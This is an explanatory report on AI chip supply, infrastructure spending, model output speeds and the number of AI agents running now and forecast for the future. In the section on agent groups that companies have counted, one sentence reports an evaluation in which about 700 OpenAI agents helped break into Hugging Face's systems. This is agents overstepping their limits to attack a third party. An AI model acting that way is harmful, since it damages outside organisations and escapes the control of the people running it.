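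Chip plants have so far kept up partly because each chip has become much more powerful. Epoch AI's sales data show that Nvidia sold about 1.03 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, down from 1.07 million a year earlier, but their total computing power was nearly three times as great. The plants still had to make more silicon, because each Blackwell chip joins two large processors. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the growth of the largest systems about equally to more chips and better chips, each of which multiplied computing power by about 1.6 a year.

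Manufacturers can still raise output quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100 equivalents, double the previous quarter's total and about 2.5 times the figure for Google's chips a year earlier. But a new plant takes several years to build, so how many advanced chips the world can make in 2028 depends largely on the plants already under construction.

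Money may become the tightest limit. Spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, and building faster would require dramatic economic changes, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings.

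Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49 times a year, so for the total computing power of chips sold annually to grow 2.5 times a year, spending would have to grow about 1.7 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or close to 7% of the world's current economic output. Growth of 3.3 times a year would require about $24 trillion in 2030, or a fifth of current world output. Investors would pay for either only if AI were already earning far more than it does now.

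If spending instead stopped growing in 2026, chips would still improve each year, but growth in total computing power would slow to about 1.6 times a year by 2030 and then approach 1.49. At 1.49 times a year, going from one million copies to eight billion would take about 22 years, or about six if better algorithms still cut the computation per copy threefold a year. Developers would have to find those algorithms without the growing computing budgets that have funded their experiments so far.

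## How fast one copy can work

An operator with more or better chips can run more copies of a model or, within limits, run each copy faster. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 4,500 words a minute. That is between 7 and 150 times as fast as a person, depending on the human activity it is compared with.

### Human baselines

*No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023) timed 94 Dutch speakers as they talked about their lives and read short texts. They averaged 176 to 180 words a minute when talking, 160 when reading aloud and 252 when reading silently. Individual silent reading speeds ranged from 129 to 878 words a minute.

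Measured reading speed also depends on the method. Primativo, Spinelli and colleagues (2016) note in *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing "Speed Limits" on Reading Rate* that published estimates range from 100 to 1,500 words a minute. When their experiments showed words in rapid succession, people read nearly 1,200 words a minute if they only had to recognise the words, but 800 if there were more words than short-term memory could hold.

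People type much more slowly than they talk. Most computer users type 30 to 60 words a minute and a few exceed 120, according to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*. The underlying study, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues' *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, covered 168,000 volunteers.

Forecasters usually compare AI's speed with the speed of human thinking, which nobody can time in the same way. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes people think at 10 words per second, as Davidson did in 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI used 380 words per minute, or a little over 6 per second.

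| Human activity | Words per minute | Speed of a model writing 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 30 to 60 | 75 to 150 times as fast |
| Talking | about 180 | 25 times |
| Silent reading | about 250 | 18 times |
| Thinking, Epoch AI's assumption | 380 | 12 times |
| Thinking, Dean's assumption | 600 | 7.5 times |

The typing row exaggerates an AI system's advantage at most jobs. A programmer who types 50 words a minute spends much of the day reading, thinking and waiting, so typing faster would barely help. An agent's output includes its reasoning as well as its finished code, so human thinking speed is the fairer comparison, although it is also the least certain figure.

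Information theory offers another way to estimate the speed of thought. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed many human activities and found that the information that affects the outcome tends to flow at about 10 bits per second, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) recounts. In typing, for example, pressing a different key changes the result and counts as information, while small variations in finger movement don't. If English carries about one bit per character, a word and the space after it carry about six bits. Thinking at ten words per second would then be 60 bits per second, six times the rate in the survey. At the survey's rate, a model writing 100 tokens per second would be about 45 times as fast as a person, instead of 7.5 times.

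The figure of 10 bits per second is disputed. Speech carries about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). The paper also describes Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. That objection matters more for robots than for agents that work with text. For text, a baseline of 10 words per second is probably faster than people actually work, so multiples based on it are more likely to be too low than too high.

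### Output speeds since 2022

Models on ordinary AI chips have become only moderately faster, while specialised chips have made some of them many times faster.

| Date | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM, 540 billion weights | Google TPU v4 | 31 |
| 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion weights | Nvidia | about 150 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | Nvidia | roughly 56 |
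| November 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | Cerebras | 969 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,000 |

The first three rows come from *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), which collects measurements by Google and by Artificial Analysis. The last two are claims by Cerebras and OpenAI about their own products. Commercial services delivered about 50 to 200 tokens per second in 2024, and the chip company Groq exceeded 400, according to *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024).

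Groq and Cerebras keep a model's weights in memory on the processor itself. This memory is far faster than HBM but holds much less. A Cerebras chip takes up an entire silicon wafer. Dean lists its memory speed as 21,000 terabytes per second, about 5,800 times that of an H100, and its capacity as 44 gigabytes, about half that of an H100. Serving the largest Llama model takes about ten of these chips, at $2 million to $3 million each.

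GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is a smaller version of OpenAI's coding model at the time, and smaller models are faster on any hardware, so its speed doesn't show that the full model could run as fast. Erdil finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of a model's size, so a model with four times as many weights runs about half as fast. PaLM fits this rule closely. The version with 8 billion weights took 4 milliseconds per token, and the version with 540 billion, nearly 70 times as large, took 32.

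Newer Nvidia chips have raised top speeds slowly. In Erdil's model, one user could get at most 105 tokens per second from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on a V100 (introduced in 2017), 132 on an A100 and 152 on an H100 (2022). At a fixed cost per token, each generation raised speed by about 25%. By comparison, the world's total AI computing power more than doubles each year.

### Speed against numbers

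To produce one token for every copy, the chips must read the model's weights once and then each copy's stored context, the contents of its cache. If W is the size of the weights, K the size of one copy's stored context and B the number of copies, each step reads W + B × K. When reading memory takes up all the time:

speed per copy = bandwidth ÷ (W + B × K)

Suppose that W is 500 gigabytes, K is 5 gigabytes and the chips can read 500 terabytes per second.

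| Copies | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 550 GB | 909 | 9,090 |
| 100 | 1,000 GB | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,500 GB | 91 | 91,000 |

With 10 copies, the chips spend most of their time reading the weights, which all the copies share. Going from 10 to 100 copies cuts each copy's speed by 45% but raises total output more than fivefold. At 100 copies, the stored contexts together are as large as the weights. Going from 100 to 1,000 cuts each copy's speed by more than 80% and less than doubles total output. However many copies run, no copy can exceed 1,000 tokens per second, and their combined output can't exceed 100,000 tokens per second.

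These numbers are close to a real system's. Kimi K2.6 has 500 gigabytes of weights, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes per second, according to Epoch AI. Five gigabytes would hold about 140,000 tokens of that model's context.

An agent's stored context grows as it works, so the same number of agents run more slowly late in their tasks. *Heterogeneous Computing* (Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports that agents that operate computers exchange 20 to 30 messages with their surroundings on an average task, and that a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes exceeds a million. At Kimi K2.6's rate of about 35 kilobytes per token, the formula gives a speed of about 320 tokens per second for 100 agents with 300,000 tokens of context each, and 125 if each has a million.

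Model design can change K by a factor of ten. Mistral Large 2, a model from 2024, stores about 360 kilobytes per token, so 100,000 tokens take up 36 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6 needs about 3.5 gigabytes for the same number of tokens because it stores a compressed version and does extra arithmetic to use it. If both models had 500 gigabytes of weights, each of 100 copies would run at about 120 tokens per second with Mistral's storage and 590 with Kimi's.

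The formula also puts no limit on B, but memory has to hold all the contexts. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights and about 2,600 contexts of 5 gigabytes each. Reading a full memory takes the rack about 23 milliseconds, which allows 43 steps per second. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes and the same bandwidth, so it can hold more copies but runs only 28 steps per second when full. An H100 with a full memory runs 41. An operator who fits in as many copies as possible gets roughly the same speed per copy on all three systems, and the benefit of newer hardware is almost entirely that it can run more copies.

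### What the formula leaves out

In Epoch AI's fit to measured runs, chips reached only 30% of their rated bandwidth, and each step lost another 5 milliseconds to delays that don't depend on the amount of data. With those corrections, the example's 10 copies would run at about 115 steps per second, 100 copies at 86 and 1,000 copies at 24. The delay alone caps speed at 200 steps per second. It also weakens the trade-off between the number of copies and their speed, since cutting from 1,000 copies to 10 makes each about five times as fast instead of ten times.

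Operators recover some of this speed with speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single step. It keeps them up to the first one it rejects, then supplies its own token at that point. Erdil models the average number of tokens gained per step as:

(1 − aᵏ) ÷ (1 − a)

Here a is the chance that the large model accepts a guess and k is the number of guesses. With an 80% chance of acceptance and four guesses, each step produces about three tokens, which would raise the corrected speeds to about 350, 260 and 70 tokens per second.

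The formula also leaves out arithmetic. When there are many copies or a lot of new input, arithmetic rather than memory limits speed. Speculative decoding then helps less, because checking its guesses takes extra arithmetic.

The formula can overstate W when there are few copies. Many recent models divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Erdil calculates the share of experts in use across B copies as 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᴮ, where each token uses one in every s experts. If s is 48, ten copies use about 19% of the experts at each step and 100 copies use 88%. So the chips would read far less than 500 gigabytes for ten copies, though they would still lose the 5 milliseconds.

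### Delays between chips

An operator can make a single copy faster by spreading the model over more chips, so that each has fewer weights to read. But the chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer before any can continue. Erdil argues that this communication delay limits speed more than memory does when contexts are short.

In the simplest version of the model, the time per token on n chips is:

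time = 8 × L × h × (√n − 1) + W ÷ (n × bandwidth per chip)

L is the number of layers, and h is the time a signal takes to get from one chip to the next, about a millionth of a second at best. The 8 is there because each layer combines results four times, with two passes between chips each time. Adding chips reduces the second term but increases the first.

Llama 3 with 70 billion weights has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes. H100s read 3.3 terabytes per second each.

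| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The copy would run fastest on twenty-six chips and more slowly on a hundred. Erdil's more detailed model, which includes further delays and speculative decoding, gives maximum speeds of 122 tokens per second for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, 215 for DeepSeek-V3 and 106 for GPT-4. He took GPT-4's design from a leak.

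At the best number of chips, the time per token falls only with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling bandwidth cuts that time by about 20%. Each Groq chip has about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, which implies a speedup of about 2.9 times. In 2024, Groq was two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips, which supports the prediction. Cerebras gained much more speed, probably because signals that stay on one wafer avoid most of the delay between separate chips.

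The delays also cast doubt on some projected speeds. Dean calculated that 1,000 specialised chips in 2027 could run a model with 10 trillion weights as either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each copy would run 30 times faster in the second case, but total output would be about a fifteenth as large. The 1,350 figure assumes that communication takes no extra time. With 250 layers and each copy spread over 10 chips, Erdil's formula would add 4.3 milliseconds per token, reducing the speed to about 200 tokens per second, or perhaps 600 with speculative decoding. Faster links or fewer layers would help, so 1,350 isn't impossible, but it requires shorter delays as well as better memory.

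### What customers pay for speed

A faster copy costs more per token because fewer users share each reading of the weights. Erdil inferred how much customers value speed from the speeds that services chose to offer in 2024. The data fit best if a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast would be worth about eight times as much. This estimate assumes that competition pushes every service towards the speed its customers want, and it comes from a market of mostly people waiting for chatbots to reply.

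In February 2026, Anthropic began offering a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was up to 2.5 times as fast at six times the price. Six is about the square of 2.5, so customers who pay full price must value speed at least roughly in proportion to its square. A company running agents overnight may not care about speed at all and can buy slow, cheap tokens. Buyers therefore want different balances between speed and the number of copies, and an operator can serve both kinds by setting aside some chips for each.

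### The time to finish a task

Faster output doesn't shorten the wait if a model uses proportionally more tokens. A model that answers in 500 tokens at 35 tokens per second takes about 14 seconds. One that first reasons for 10,000 tokens takes about 95 seconds at triple that speed, though its answer may be much better.

GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for METR software tasks that take a person an hour. To match the person's time, it would have to produce 28 to 280 tokens per second, even if its tools responded instantly. To finish ten times as fast, it would need 280 to 2,800 tokens per second. At 100 tokens per second, GPT-5 would write many times faster than any human but could still take almost three hours on some of these tasks.

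METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same amount of time to work on seven machine-learning research problems, such as making a program run faster. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from extra time. Those agents used models from 2024, and newer ones can work productively for much longer. The results still show that a single speed multiple can mislead, because the agents were much faster than the experts at reaching a modest score and might never have reached a high one.

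### Amdahl's law

Even an agent that thinks quickly and uses few tokens has to wait for other things. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the parts of a job that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, nine spent thinking and writing and one waiting for a test to run. An agent that thinks and writes 50 times as fast finishes that part in 10.8 minutes. The test still takes an hour, so the whole job takes 70.8 minutes, about 8.5 times as fast as the person. Doubling the agent's speed would save only another 5.4 minutes, while halving the length of the test would save 30.

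| Share of the job sped up | That share 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 34 times | 100 times |

Short waits add up when an agent uses tools at every step. With AgentPerf's median tool delay of one second, an agent that writes 300 tokens between calls takes about 9.6 seconds per round at 35 tokens per second and 1.3 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. Generating tokens almost 29 times as fast therefore makes the agent only about 7 times as fast.

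Running an experiment can take much longer than designing it. A training run that tests a new method lasts as long as the chips need, however quickly an agent designed it. Amodei made a similar point about biology in his 2024 essay, noting that cells and animals develop at their own pace. He expected millions of copies of a powerful AI, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That would be about ten times the usual rate.

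Waiting for people can take the longest. An agent writing 100 tokens per second produces as much text as 18 people can read silently in the same time. Its manager can read a summary instead, but someone who must approve every change will soon hold the agent up. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to do a job that would take a person five hours, and a reviewer then takes 20 minutes to check it. The job takes 30 minutes in total, so it is done 10 times as fast as by the person. If the agent becomes 10 times faster but the review still takes 20 minutes, the total falls to 21 minutes, which is only about 14 times as fast as the person.

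Running more copies can make use of the waiting time without shortening it. While one copy waits for a test, the chips can run another, provided that memory can hold both contexts. A company with many separate jobs would therefore lose little from the waiting, but one urgent job would still be delayed.

Amdahl's law treats the job as fixed, which makes it too pessimistic in some cases. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers tend to take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A researcher who can think 50 times as fast might study existing data more thoroughly, simulate an experiment before running it, or prepare twenty experiments and run them all at once. An AI laboratory would probably also redesign its work around its fastest workers. Such changes can reduce the number of slow steps, but a project that ends with a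 two-year clinical trial still takes at least two years.

### A society that speeds up as a whole

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines speeding up the computers that run a simulated world and the society of minds living in it. If the minds and everything around them speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change, because their conversations, experiments and machines keep the same pace relative to their thoughts. They can notice the speedup only if they can see the outside world, where everything appears to slow down.

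People outside the society would certainly notice its speed. If it ran 50 times as fast, it would go through almost a year of its own history every week. Hutter suggests that outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind, since a week of recordings would take 50 weeks to watch at human speed. Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but could convey information only as fast as a human brain can absorb it. Eventually, he argues, outsiders would no longer understand what they were watching.

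The better way to compare AI with human workers is to count inventions or finished jobs per calendar year, as people outside the AI society would. If every part of that society speeds up by the same factor, its yearly output rises by that factor too. Amdahl's law doesn't reduce the gain, because no part stays slow.

Hutter also considers speeding up only the agent or only its surroundings. If only the agent speeds up, it can think more about each observation but receives less new information per hour of its own thought. If only the surroundings speed up, the agent has more information for each decision but less time to consider it. He compares this to slow colleagues suddenly starting to answer quickly. Either change can improve decisions up to a point, after which the agent lacks the information to make use of more thought, or the time to make use of more information.

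Faster AI copies in today's world are closer to the case where only the agent speeds up. For a mind running 50 times as fast as a human one, a message that takes 200 milliseconds to cross the world and back would seem to take 10 seconds, and an eight-hour training run would seem to last almost 17 days. The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers a mind running at a million times human speed, for which the same message would seem to take more than two days. The post adds that if a mind ran on the same hardware as its computers, upgrading that hardware would not make the computers seem any faster.

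Current AI models may not experience the wait while a tool runs. An instance produces no tokens until the result arrives, then continues as though there had been no delay. The delay still takes up calendar time and the operator's computer memory.

Hutter contrasts using extra computing power to make minds faster with using it to add more minds. With more minds, each individual thinks no faster, but the larger society can still produce more inventions in a year. People outside could follow any one member's work, though not everyone's. In mathematics, a society of AI copies could speed up all parts of the work almost equally, because almost all of it can happen on the same chips. It couldn't do so in medicine without much faster ways to test treatments on people.

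## How many agents run now, and how many will be wanted

Epoch AI's lowest estimate is that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million frontier agents. The largest groups that companies have publicly counted had 10,000 to 30,000 agents running at once. These counts are a small and unrepresentative sample, because most agents work for customers and only the companies serving them can see how many there are.

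### Groups that companies have counted

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at any one time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That count excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms and those run by its customers. Running around the clock, 30,000 agents would work as many hours as about 126,000 full-time employees. Anthropic also reported that a system monitoring agents' actions analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those all came from this platform, each agent made a decision roughly every 80 seconds.

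In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens.

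Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, which implies 41 output tokens per second for each agent. That is close to the 35 per second in Epoch AI's capacity estimates, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through and the number running probably varied. One person thinking at Epoch AI's figure for human speed would need more than 2,000 years of working days to think through as many tokens as the agents produced in total.

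OpenAI executives put the cost of the work on the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the total was between $2 million and $9 million, each agent-hour cost about $2 to $10. The work took roughly 180 times as many agent-hours as a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

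Another count became public after an evaluation went wrong. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the test and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of these groups would need much of the world's hardware. Even if each chip ran only one agent, the low end for frontier models, 30,000 agents would occupy less than 1% of the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

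### Token traffic

Companies disclose how many tokens they process more often than how many agents they run. Google processed 980 trillion tokens a month across its products in July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion by October, more than 20 times as many as a year earlier. By May 2026 the monthly total had passed 3.2 quadrillion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. From October to May, it grew at a rate of a little under fivefold a year, much more slowly than before.

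Some of this traffic comes from developers who connect their own software to Google's models. The investor Tunguz noted that this developer traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to 10 billion in the fourth. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported a rise from 16 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to 22 billion in the second. In October the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported 32 billion. The traffic grew about 4.6-fold over the year, the same factor as Epoch AI's index of the world's capacity for agents in the year to mid-2026.

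Estimating the number of running instances from token counts requires knowing what share of the tokens the models wrote rather than only read. Google's total for May was about 1.2 billion tokens per second. If the models wrote all of them, at 35 tokens per second per instance, about 34 million instances were running. If each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the number falls to 3.8 million. If all the traffic came from agents with long sessions, it could be under 200,000.

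The last figure is so low because the model rereads an agent's whole history at every step, as Quartz explains. If a session starts with S tokens and each of n steps adds d more, the total read is:

tokens read = n × S + d × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000 tokens, 300 of which the agent writes. After 100 steps, the agent has written 30,000 tokens and its record is 110,000 tokens long. But the model rereads the record at each step, so it has read about 6 million tokens, some 98% of which was rereading. After 200 steps, it would have read about 22 million, nearly four times as many for twice the steps.

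Real logs look similar. Tom's Hardware reported that one consultancy found 96% of the input to its own coding agents in September was old conversation. A Stanford study cited by Quartz found that agents' coding tasks used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code reasoning, and that token use could differ by a factor of 30 between two runs of the same task.

The same caution applies to the claim that AI agents now use AI more than people do. In August 2026, OpenRouter's seven-day average was 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. The two had been equal in February, and since then agent traffic had grown 14-fold and human traffic 2.8-fold. But more than 85% of the agents' tokens were cached prompts, which leaves at most 1.1 trillion new ones. That is less than the human total, although some of the human tokens were probably cached too.

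OpenRouter also has to guess who is using its service. It labels each customer's access key as agent, human or mixed, based on seven signals such as how often the user's software calls tools and how long it pauses between requests. The mixed group grew 4.7-fold over the same period, and the agents' lead depends on how one divides that group between agents and humans.

### Why nobody has a full count

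Companies choose which usage figures to disclose, and they use different units. Microsoft has said it expects over 250 customers to use more than a trillion tokens a year, and Google has said nearly 500 of its cloud customers used that many in the past year. Neither figure gives the number of agents, because a trillion tokens a year could come from a few thousand long sessions a day or from millions of short ones.

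Models that people run on their own computers are even harder to count. Pichai said Google's small open models had been downloaded over 900 million times. But a downloaded model may never run, or a company may copy it onto a thousand machines, and Google might not know.

Even with full access to the records, anyone counting agents would have to decide whether to include one that is waiting for a test to finish, or one that has waited days for its user to approve a change. The large providers could agree on a rule and count their own sessions from their server logs. If even five or six of them published their counts, estimates of the world total would be much more reliable. They have little commercial reason to publish, since competitors could use the counts to infer how busy their chips are.

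### Forecasting from what people will want

Without a census, forecasters can start from the uses people might have for AI. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, takes this approach. It counts only "digital minds", defined by five traits: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. Shiller scores each system from 1 to 3 on each trait, then squares the total and divides it by 225, the highest possible square, to get a degree of mindedness. A system with a total of 10 therefore counts as about twice as minded as one with a total of 7.

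A system can qualify as a digital mind without having all five traits, and Shiller leaves open whether any such system would be conscious. Much of today's AI still wouldn't qualify. Shiller thinks AI may be able to write code and answer questions without being a digital mind, so the forecast may exclude most of the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI counted.

In one of two methods, Shiller lists possible uses, including virtual friends, tutors, pets, office workers, researchers and game characters. Shiller then estimates when a good enough product will appear for each use, how many potential customers it will have and how quickly they will adopt it, and adds up the results.

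Shiller counts roles, which can far outnumber the instances running. If one model on one group of chips talks to a hundred people as their friend, he counts a hundred virtual friends. Each is active for about six hours a week, so out of 100 million virtual friends, about 3.6 million would be running at once on average. Simulated people living in a virtual world would run continuously.

The other method starts from the world's AI computing power, assigns a share of it to digital minds and divides by the computation each one needs. In one of Shiller's examples, the world's chips perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per second in 2050 and 0.1% of that goes to digital minds. If each needs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, that share could run 20,000 of them. Shiller's main results instead use the computation needed to run Llama 2 7B, a small model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. At 10 tokens per second,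 it needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so the same 0.1% could run about 140 billion copies.

| Year | By use, median | By use, mean | By chips, moderate growth and a 0.01% share | By chips, optimistic growth and a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
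| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion | 2.2 billion | 249 billion |

By 2050, the use-based median reaches 1.3 billion digital minds and the mean 12 billion. Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% range spanning several orders of magnitude. The early-2030s figure rests mostly on the mean and the chip-based results, since the use-based median is still under 5 million in 2030.

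That median is probably too low, because Shiller got it by adding up the medians for each use. A use with a 40% chance of catching on has a median of zero, even if it would involve a billion digital minds when it did. The mean includes such cases, and much of the mean comes from a few unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of AI workers or simulated people.

In the median estimate, most digital minds are companions, assistants and game characters. People have time for only so many of these, so their number depends on the size of the human population. The 1.3 billion in 2050 would be about one for every six people alive today. The number used for research and simulation isn't limited by people's time. Robots are a small part of the total, because software is cheaper to copy and easier to improve.

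The chip-based figures are less certain because they rely on a 7-billion-weight model from 2023, which falls well short on several of the five traits. Running GPT-5 at the same speed takes 7 to 43 times as much computation, which would cut the 2030 figure from 44 million to between 1 and 6 million. But a share of 0.01% is tiny, and companies would use more of their chips for digital minds if customers wanted them. Shiller therefore expects people's interest, and their comfort with personable machines, to limit the numbers more than computing power does.

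### What business forecasts count

Banks and market researchers also publish forecasts about agents, but most don't estimate how many are running. According to Quartz, Goldman Sachs expects people and software to send AI systems 23 billion queries a day by 2030, up from 5 billion, with agents responsible for about 30%. That would be about 7 billion agent queries a day. About 5 million agents would be running at once if each query took a minute, or about 290 million if each took an hour.

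In 2025 Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip maker AMD, spoke of adding the equivalent of billions of virtual users, a description of the load on computers. The research firm Gartner predicts that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, but a project can involve one agent or ten thousand. Tom's Hardware reports that 40% of respondents from large organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% the year before.

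These figures can't confirm or refute Shiller's, because the business surveys would not count virtual friends, and an agent that processes invoices would probably not count as a digital mind.

### Will customers pay for the capacity?

Li and Bye compared what customers seem likely to spend with the number of agents that chips shipped through 2027 could run. If 20% of those chips' computing power earned money at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has recently been growing fivefold a year, and if that continues, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

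On that trend, the developers could fill only 4% to 8% of the computing power with paying work at today's prices. To fill the whole 20%, they would have to sell 2.6 to 5.3 times as much, and whether that would raise their revenue depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, ε. An elasticity of 2 means that a price cut of 1% raises the amount sold by about 2%. If ε is constant, selling k times as much requires:

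new price = old price × k^(−1/ε)

new revenue = old revenue × k^(1 − 1/ε)

The table starts from $1 trillion of revenue at today's prices.

| Elasticity | Price needed to sell 2.6 times as much | Revenue | Price needed to sell 5.3 times as much | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% of today's | $0.4 trillion | 4% of today's | $0.2 trillion |
| 1 | 38% | $1.0 trillion | 19% | $1.0 trillion |
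| 2 | 62% | $1.6 trillion | 43% | $2.3 trillion |

If the elasticity is below 1, there is a glut, and developers lose revenue by running their chips at full capacity. Above 1, cheaper agents attract enough new work to raise revenue. But even at an elasticity of 2, revenue would be well below the $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion that the same work would bring in at current prices.

A reader of Li and Bye's article objected to using current prices, arguing that prices for access to models have been halving every quarter. But falling prices needn't reduce what a chip earns. If the price of a task halves because the task takes half the computation, the same chip can do twice as many tasks and earn as much as before, provided customers want twice as many done.

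In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July that the company was still short of capacity. Google's cloud revenue for the third quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, and the company was still adding capacity to keep up with demand, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

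A shortage in 2026 is only weak evidence about 2028, when much more hardware will be running. Goldman Sachs expects token use to grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase 39-fold over the same period and outpace demand even if models became no more efficient. Google's recent traffic has grown twice as fast as Goldman's forecast, but that growth may slow as traffic gets larger.

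Building ahead of demand is also expensive. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $9.1 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than its operations brought in, its second such quarter in a row. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt during the quarter, and analysts expected the shortfalls to continue into 2027.

If there is a glut, it will probably hurt investors before it leaves many chips idle. Once a company has paid for a chip and a building, running an agent costs little more than the electricity. That electricity costs less than 10 cents an hour per agent, assuming the power use measured in AgentPerf, one to five frontier agents per chip, and a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner would rather sell an hour of agent work for 50 cents than switch the chip off. The number of agents could therefore keep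 rising for a year or two while chip owners lost money, and then grow more slowly because the owners had ordered fewer chips.

Even cheap agents need useful work, and someone often has to assign it and check the results. If one person can direct ten agents, 171 million agents would need 17 million supervisors. Research might use many agents with less supervision, as the Navier–Stokes project did. Running a thousand projects of that size at once would take 10 million agents. But if each 88-hour project cost $5 million, keeping a thousand running all year would cost about $500 billion, and few open questions are worth as much to anyone as a Millennium Prize problem was to OpenAI.

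### Robots need bodies

A company with enough chips can start another 10,000 software agents within hours, but building another 10,000 robots would take factories, parts and workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
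| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

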